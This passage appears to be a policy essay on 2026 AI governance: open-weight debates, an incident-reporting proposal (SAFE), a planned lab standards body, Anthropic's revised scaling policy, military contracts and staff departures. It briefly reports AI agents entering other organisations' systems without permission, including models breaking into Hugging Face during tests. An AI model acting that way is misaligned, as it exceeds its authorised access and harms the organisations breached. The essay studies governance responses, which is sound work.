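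Amodei agreed with much of the letter in the statement Anthropic published within days of it. He accepted that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while defending a population would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

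Amodei also thought a ban on Chinese models would not address the main dangers, because it would bind American businesses, which are unlikely to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He most feared that an authoritarian government would overtake the US and use AI for military dominance or repression, possibly with a model it never released. He therefore asked the US government to stop sales of advanced chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

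Many in the industry were unconvinced. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to cripple open source. The Next Web thought the company was being inconsistent. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models. Anthropic could not practically check users' nationality, so it had switched off both models worldwide. It protested that the order achieved little because other companies' models had similar abilities. Supporters of open weights could make the same argument against a ban on Chinese models. But The Next Web conceded that Anthropic could coherently answer that selling access to a model one controls is different from giving its weights away.

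The charge of self-interest is hard to dismiss, because less distillation and fewer chips for China would both hurt Anthropic's competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, even though it would have protected Anthropic's business more directly.

Anthropic combined exit with voice by explaining its refusal in public. But its statement came after the letter, when most signatories had already committed. Amodei might have had more influence over the two disputed claims while the letter was still a draft. He also didn't say why Anthropic had stayed out of the alliance, whose members would go on to write rules.

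### Accident reports without the leading labs

A week after its launch, the alliance had more than 120 members and a proposal for a confidential reporting scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. SAFE covers AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software and other computer systems.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft terms. Members would report any case in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission or exposed confidential information. They would also report a system that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. A member would have to report even if it had believed the target was a simulation. Members would also report some near misses and keep detailed records of what the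 agent did. The draft sets these deadlines:

- Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data.
- They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless legal or security reasons prevented it.
- They would report on repairs within 90 days.

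On paper this is stricter than anything the Frontier Model Forum has published about its own agreement. The labs' absence may even have helped, since the Forum's earlier advice suggests that they might have asked for looser terms. In May the Forum had warned against broad definitions of reportable incidents and against deadlines too short for a proper investigation. That advice was about compulsory reports to governments, and the Forum favoured voluntary channels for near misses, so the advice doesn't directly contradict SAFE.

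The companies that led the drafting also had less to lose from strict terms. Most of them mainly sell chips, software or security services, and Hugging Face had been the victim of a break-in. Companies can more easily agree to a strict reporting duty if others are likely to have most of the accidents.

But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had all reached real systems during tests, are not members of the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive questioned how much support SAFE could win without OpenAI and Anthropic. To illustrate the effect of coverage with made-up numbers, suppose there are 100 reportable incidents a year, 70 of them at companies outside the alliance. If members report 90% of theirs, SAFE receives 27 reports. A looser rule that every company accepted would bring in more reports if companies reported over 27% of their incidents.

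The draft offers companies little protection if they report. The alliance based SAFE on NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports. Pilots have good reason to use that system because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE has no such safe harbour. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been very little pushback, but supporting a proposal is much easier for a company than filing its first embarrassing report.

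SAFE and the Forum's agreement also deal with different problems. If a developer found that its model could help design a virus, it could warn the Forum, but it would have nothing to report to SAFE because no system had been breached. If a hospital's AI agent leaked patient records, the hospital could report it to SAFE, but it is not a member of the Forum. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE would also review everything around the model, including its tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. Such reviews could find the kind of error that left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet.

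On 2 September the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over governance of the alliance from Nvidia. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the change was meant to give competitors a neutral home. With a major chip supplier no longer in charge, the three labs have one less reason to stay out. But Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a proposal open for comment after the move. By early December there was no public sign that SAFE had begun taking reports or that any of the three labs had joined.

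The alliance's tools are more developed than its rules. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists contributions such as Amazon's language for limiting what an agent may do and Uber's system for reconstructing an agent's actions. Much of this software is open source, so Anthropic and OpenAI can use it without joining. They therefore lose little access to tools by staying outside, and the members lose only the tools the two labs might have contributed.

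### A standards authority without the open-weight developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning their own standards body. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

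According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and approve independent auditors. The founders had not decided whether it should also run tests. CAISI already does some of this, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources.

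Specifying what the promises require could matter a great deal, because all three companies have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near agreed danger thresholds. A common rule could make it harder for one company to retreat alone, but the companies could use the authority to agree on weaker promises.

The three companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Most brokers have to belong to it by law, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. The AI authority would have no government oversight, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Without a legal duty to join, a company that disliked a ruling could leave, as the large American banks left their climate alliance.

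Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of assessments. The authority could include them later if their models became capable enough, and it would decide how to measure capability. A fixed threshold, such as a certain level of hacking ability, would bring in the leading open-weight developers fairly soon, since UK AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind. But if the authority covered only the most advanced models at the time, a developer that always stayed six months behind would never have to take part, however dangerous its models became.

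Some people in the industry fear that the authority will shut out competitors, especially open-weight developers. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them and belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so it has its own interest in the outcome. Still, the objection has some force, because developers left out at first would avoid the cost of assessments but might later face standards they had no part in writing. For example, developers who release weights could not follow a rule that every developer must monitor how people use its models.

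A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised the more basic objection that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to answer public concern without solving the problem. The authority had not yet done anything to disprove this, as there was no public sign by early December 2026 that it had launched, chosen a chief executive or published any rules.

### Weaker, narrower or divided

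| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open-weights letter | Open Secure AI Alliance | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Did not sign | Not a member | Planning it |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed late | Not a member | Planning it |
| Google | Member | Signed late | Not a member | Planning it |
| Microsoft | Member | Signed | Member | No reported role |
| Amazon | Member | Signed | Member | No reported role |
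| Meta | Member | Signed | Not a member | Not expected at first |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Signed | Founder | No reported role |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Not a member | Signed late | Member | No reported role |

There is little evidence that the labs' absence has made any forum's rules weaker. The alliance had no earlier rules to relax, and its first draft was demanding. The final version will be better evidence, because companies can still ask for longer deadlines or more exceptions. If the alliance loosened SAFE to attract OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs would have weakened the rules by holding out for better terms in exchange for joining.

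The rules are clearly narrower than they would be if everyone belonged to a single body. SAFE deals with accidents involving agents, but has no authority over the labs that build many of the most capable agents. The planned authority would cover those labs but, at first, few or none of the open-weight developers. SAFE also doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and Amodei considered such testing the most important safeguard against misuse. If the three labs had joined the alliance, they might have pushed for such a rule, but members that release open weights would have had good reason to resist it.

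The work is also becoming divided, since SAFE and the authority both plan to write rules for reporting incidents. Suppose that the same mistake in isolating test machines causes accidents at four companies, and investigators recognise a pattern only after seeing three cases. A single body that received all four reports would notice the pattern, but if two companies report to each body, neither will see enough cases, even though all four companies have followed the rules. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum and the alliance, but the Forum's confidentiality rules may prevent them from passing on what they learn.

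Public disclosure can partly make up for this. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, and neither company needed a shared reporting scheme. Japan, the European Union, the US and the United Nations all have projects on AI safety standards, which adds to the division. The think tank CEPA called the result "a cacophony rather than solutions".

### Who gained influence over government

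The alliance gave its members a new channel for lobbying, and on its website it invites them to help shape guidance for policymakers. But the leading labs kept their own channels. The Frontier Model Forum testified to a House subcommittee in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council in September.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order. According to 李's summary, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. The opponents thus blocked a federal body, but the three labs got the chance to write the first version of the rules.

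Shared membership in a forum does not guarantee agreement. Meta had belonged to the Frontier Model Forum alongside all three labs since 2024, but its chief executive, Zuckerberg, still opposed their plan.

Huang's influence probably came more from Nvidia's importance and his access to the president than from the alliance. On 14 September, Huang was on stage at a conference, dismissing predictions that AI could destroy humanity, when Donald Trump phoned him. Trump had also called such warnings hoaxes. Because the president already agreed with the opponents of stricter rules, the labs would have struggled to win such rules whichever forums they joined.

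OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Anthropic did not, but the federal plan that all three wanted stalled anyway. This doesn't prove that signing was useless, because the order may already have been in trouble before the letter appeared. Still, there is no sign that OpenAI and Google gained more influence over the plan than Anthropic did, even though Anthropic took most of the public criticism.

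## Does the argument mean that careful organisations should always stay?

Anthropic declined to sign the open-weights letter or join the alliance that followed, but on the larger question of whether to keep developing more powerful models, it argues for staying in. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop if it could not make them safe enough, even if other developers continued. It reasoned that if careful developers stop, careless ones will lead. The same reasoning could persuade a company to remain in a weak industry forum, or a worried researcher to keep working for an employer they distrust.

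### Anthropic's case for staying in the race

Anthropic made the promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy listed levels of dangerous ability and the protections each one required, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead lists precautions Anthropic will take whatever others do. It also recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

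The argument holds only if rivals keep going when the careful developer stops. The developer must also lose influence by stopping, for example because it no longer has the newest models to study, and it must use its influence for safety, not just for its own growth.

Suppose a careful developer causes harm *h* by doing some piece of work, and a less careful one would cause harm *k* by doing all of it. If the careful developer leaves, rivals take over a share *g* of the work. If it stays, its influence prevents an amount *i* of harm by others, but its presence also causes an amount *c*, perhaps by speeding up the race or making weak rules look respectable. Staying does less harm than leaving if:

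*h* + *c* < *g* × *k* + *i*

When *h* is 2, *k* is 5 and the other two quantities are zero, staying is better only if rivals would take over more than 40% of the work. If the developer's influence prevents 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to 20%. If its presence also causes 1.5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, but most of the dispute over Anthropic's policy is about how large they are.

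Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The first two rows below apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors can show strong protections | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
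| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from the others, describes the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says this case has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve the company's risk report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

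Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, argues that the old promise was a mistake. The next level of protection would have meant defending models against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He thinks pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. But he does not rule out a pause, and he credits the old policy with pushing the company to build strong filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

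*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the promise was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor reached a danger threshold without similar ones. Anthropic used to start with strict protections that it could relax if others were lax, whereas it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if others are strict or if it has a clear lead.

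Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. A company that must pause once its model reaches a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has reached it. They also preferred an open admission to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place. However, they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

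### An argument that could excuse anything

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also welcomed the honesty but was much more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warned that pointing to worse competitors could become a "universal excuse" for going ahead, however great the risk. The old footnote applied only if a competitor had reached the threshold or was about to, but he argued that under the new policy Anthropic is willing to reach it first.

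An invented example shows why the excuse is hard to refute. Suppose three developers together create a 12% risk of catastrophe. If any one of them stops, the others take over most of its work and the risk falls only to 11%. If all three stop, it falls to 2%. Each can truthfully say that its decision changes the risk by one percentage point, and by that reasoning all three continue. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position similarly.

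Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that everyone stop. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to catch up. He may well be right about those companies, but each of them can say the same about its own rivals, and outsiders can't check what any of them would do.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their own promises. By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs, which fits the prediction. But in April 2025 OpenAI had already allowed itself to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the excuse that competitors were less careful was already spreading before Anthropic adopted its new policy.

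One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to ask whether the reasoning would ever require the developer to stop. Anthropic's policy would require the company to delay in one case, if it were clearly ahead. But Anthropic judges its own lead and has a commercial reason to think it is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a document in which Karnofsky sets out when it would be right for Anthropic to pause alone, but nobody outside can hold the company to it while it stays private.

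### Adding another competitor

The policy treats the race as happening whether or not Anthropic takes part. Critics reply that a careful developer is also a competitor whose presence makes the others hurry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser promises speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their promises further.

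Anthropic's own history gives this objection some support. Mowshowitz recalls that many people, including Anthropic employees, used to say that the company would not push the limits of what AI could do. By early 2026 he considered its models clearly among the most advanced. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion privately. But if Anthropic had never existed, some of its money and researchers would have gone to OpenAI or Google, so the race would have slowed by less than Anthropic's full contribution to it.

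The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It objected that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accused the company of promoting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

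The signers included safety researchers, a founder of Hugging Face, a founder of xAI and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, so they can't all have objected to the same thing. One signer was the economist Oliver Hart, whose model with Broccardo and Zingales usually favours shareholders who stay and vote over those who sell. A public statement about one company does little to show that other companies would be safer without it.

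Anthropic says it is trying to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. There is some evidence that other companies follow its lead. It published the first policy of its kind, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI also let in outside assessors soon after Anthropic did. However, rivals that copy Anthropic when it raises its standards may also copy it when it lowers them, so its influence helps only while its example is better than the one they would otherwise follow.

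### Lending a good name to weak rules

A respected member can make a group look stricter than it is, as Global Witness may have done for the Kimberley Process. A careful AI company can do the same for a forum, and a careful researcher can do it for an employer.

Several critics say this happened with Anthropic's promise to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied there to Karnofsky's defence of the new policy. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the earlier policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to stricter rules.

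Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He agreed that the early policy and many employees' statements had made the promises sound more binding than they were, and called this poor judgement. He thought the policy had played some part in recruitment, but doubted that it had made regulation less likely.

Whether voluntary promises discourage regulation matters more than whether they are sincere. Suppose the promises prevent 2 units of harm and a law would prevent 20. If the promises reassure politicians and lower the chance of passing the law from 40% to 25%, the expected loss is 3 units, more than the 2 the promises prevent. In this example, the promises do net harm if they lower the law's chances by more than 10 percentage points.

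The evidence in AI points at least partly the other way. According to Williams and Freund, safety policies modelled on Anthropic's became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the European Union's rules. These laws require companies to have and publish such policies, a requirement that would have been harder to impose if no company had already written one. Karnofsky points out that none of these laws comes close to requiring a pause or especially ambitious protections. Voluntary policies may have made modest laws more likely and strict ones less likely, and nobody has separated the two effects.

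A member that stays can limit the damage by criticising the group. Williams and Freund said Anthropic should press harder for regulation if it believed only collective action could solve the problem. In June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Four months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause alone.

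### Who takes over refused military work?

The clearest cases of someone else filling the gap come from military contracts, because the customer usually wants the work done whoever does it.

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and soon afterwards it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

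The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data company that openly seeks military work and had no comparable ban, became the best known of them. Maven later grew from a tool for analysing video into a system that helps commanders choose targets. Google's employees had enough influence to change their company's decision but not to stop the programme, because other companies were willing to take the work, just as other investors are willing to buy a polluter's shares.

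Google's ban didn't last either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was about the terms of military work, not whether to do it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. When Anthropic would not give way by a late-February deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict defence contractors' use of Claude.

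OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night, and Sam Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits. According to Frontier Voices, the difference was that Altman accepted the Pentagon's assurance that it would follow existing law. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine public data into detailed profiles of people. Within days, under criticism, OpenAI said it would add more explicit wording against domestic surveillance.

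So OpenAI filled the gap almost at once, but its safety grade is only slightly lower than Anthropic's, and its terms at least resembled the ones Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic's refusal probably helped to improve those terms, because it had made the two disputed uses public and customers and OpenAI employees were watching. About seventy of those employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Google's departure from Maven had no such visible effect on its successors, perhaps because Google had objected to the kind of work rather than to particular terms that another company could copy.

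Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked them, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for its public position, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the supply-chain label while it considered the case. These rulings matter for any supplier that wants to bargain over terms, because if a government can punish a company for refusing, few will risk it, and the threat to leave will lose most of its force.

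### Do insiders keep their influence?

The argument for staying assumes that a member who remains can still change decisions. Hirschman's loyal members stay to repair an organisation, but they need someone who listens. The AI companies have a mixed record of listening.

Anthropic was founded by seven people who left OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts with Altman also played a part. The founders later wrote the safety policy that OpenAI and others followed, and they may have influenced OpenAI more as competitors than they had as employees. But they also gave OpenAI a strong new rival. It is unknown what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed.

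More people left OpenAI in 2024. The Decoder reported that at least seven employees working on the safety of very advanced AI had gone since November 2023, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team studying how to control future superintelligent systems. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven over alleged leaks. Leike said safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August.

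If demanding members keep standards high, OpenAI should have become clearly less careful after such members left. In some respects it did not. It ran worst-case tests of gpt-oss a year later, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. But OpenAI failed for several days to notice its own models breaking into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company divided that team's work among existing teams, though OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. Staff, laws and competitors also changed during those two years, so neither the good signs nor the bad ones can be attributed to the departures.

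Many of those who left also went to work for another developer. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in 2024. For the industry as a whole, this mainly changed where careful people worked.

Staying has its own risks. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in,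 although talking to METR was his job. The three said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, other employees who are unsure which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired will probably have fewer of them. In their letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI announced its first assessors, including METR, the following month, but Altman had made the promise before the dismissals, so the letter may not have prompted the announcement.

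Employees are safer when they speak together. Staff at several companies did so in "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition to the US government. A copy of the first day's list has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. By early August, the petition had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

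As Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the petition asked for tools that could slow automated AI development if necessary, not for a slowdown now. This probably helped it attract senior people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their support also makes the petition a weak test of whether employees can change their employers' minds, since signing is easy when the boss has signed too. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed it within a week. In September, state lawmakers went further in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on the labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing development. By early December, none of this had produced the tools the employees had asked for.

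Jacob Coxon tried both voice and exit. He was one of the signers in July, when he still worked at Anthropic, and few people outside the industry noticed his name. His resignation in September made headlines around the world. It also drew a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes his public reply, in which he agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. As in East Germany, a public departure gave people inside an occasion to speak. But a resignation attracts attention only once, and Coxon, unlike Hubinger, can no longer object to a particular decision at Anthropic before the company makes it.

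### When to stay and when to leave

None of these cases supports a rule that careful organisations should always stay. Whether a member should stay seems to depend on how easily others can replace it, how much it changes the group from inside, and what the group gains from its presence.

| Question | Favours staying | Favours leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do the work instead? | A much less careful rival could take over quickly | Nobody could for some time, or the successor would be about as careful |
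| Does the member change decisions? | It can name decisions that came out differently because it was there | It keeps losing on the issues it cares about most |
| Does its name mislead outsiders? | They can check the rules themselves, or the member criticises them openly | They trust weak rules because it belongs |
| Would anyone respond to its exit? | The group would hardly notice | The group would lose something it needs, or the exit would reveal a hidden problem |
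| Could it come back? | A departure would be permanent | It could return on better terms |

These tests can give different results for the same company. Refusing a military contract rarely stops the work, so a company should refuse only if it can't accept taking part, or if a public refusal is likely to improve the terms. Holding back the most capable model gains time, and if Anthropic had a clear lead, delaying would be the better choice even under its own policy.

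A company that leaves an industry forum leaves no work for a rival to take over, so the main reason to stay is influence. A careful company that has repeatedly lost votes on what it considers essential gains little from staying, and its membership may make the forum look stricter than it is. But a company that leaves over a single lost vote gives up its chance to influence the next one. It could instead stay and refuse to endorse a particular rule.

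The case for staying in the AI race itself has the weakest evidence on the most important questions. Anthropic has clearly influenced other companies' policies, but no one knows how much its presence has sped up AI development, or whether its rivals would slow down if it did. Because Anthropic judges these questions itself and profits from staying, its argument would be more convincing if it published the conditions under which it would stop even if competitors continued.

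## What can keep standards up when careful members leave?

Even if Anthropic published the conditions under which it would stop, its rivals could still carry on. When careful organisations leave, something else has to put pressure on the developers that remain. The main candidates are laws, rules set by hubs and the companies they depend on, safety work that stays public, and ways of leaving that preserve some influence.

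### What the law requires of open-weight developers

Laws can help keep standards up because a company usually can't escape them without giving up a market, whereas it can resign from a forum and keep its customers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to anyone in the EU market who offers a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers who use a free and open-source licence are exempt from two duties to document their model, unless it has systemic risk, meaning it could do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk, for example because they have many users.

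According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a systemic-risk model, open or closed, must notify the Commission. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds, under *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (Springlex, 2024).

These duties apply to the most capable models, which matter most for deliberate misuse, but not to most of the models people download. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* mentions eight small models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, that the Commission used as examples. Each took at most 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train, about a fifteenth of the threshold. Several of the popular Qwen models are of similar size.

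Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information, examine models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, but billions of euros for Meta.

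The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. Its weak point is capacity, since the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line, according to EUbusiness, so many older models don't have to comply yet.

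The Act also formally covers a foreign developer that has no office in Europe and only posts weights, because it treats a direct download as one way of putting a model on the market. PPC Land reports that developers can avoid responsibility for what others build on their model by explicitly excluding the EU, but a licence term doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the file. A company with no assets or customers in Europe could also ignore a fine. If the AI Office ordered it to withdraw a dangerous model, existing copies would remain. The Act therefore has the most force over developers that want European business, and before they release a model.

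### What Meta's refusal changed

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary rules on transparency, copyright and safety that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication* quotes Meta's statement that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

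Meta's legal duties stayed the same, but it now has to find its own way to prove that it meets them. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. By contrast, a company that stays out of the Open Secure AI Alliance would have no obligations under the alliance's SAFE proposal.

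The code places fewer demands on open-weight developers after release. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages them to build in safeguards beforehand and warn the companies that will use the model about its risks.

### Whom the American state laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect then and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called a first for an American state.

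All three laws target large developers of the most advanced models. In California and New York, "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a developer that gives away highly capable models may still earn little. The laws could therefore miss some of the same open-weight developers that the planned standards authority would leave out at first. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company that does no business there.

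### Proposals to test every capable model

The California and New York laws don't require a model to pass an outside test before release. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly and another can publish a similar one after hardly any testing. They propose a tiered system in which the evidence of a model's safety determines how openly its developer may release it. Amodei has called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, which would address the same gap.

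Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how the US government could partly keep standards up with its existing powers. CAISI would test models and publish the results. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would then write standards for all models, large or small, open or closed, American or foreign. NIST can't make its standards binding, but its guidance on protecting sensitive government information later became a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies and business customers might adopt the new standards first, followed by government buyers. Finally, the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting certain Chinese models, under powers it used against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

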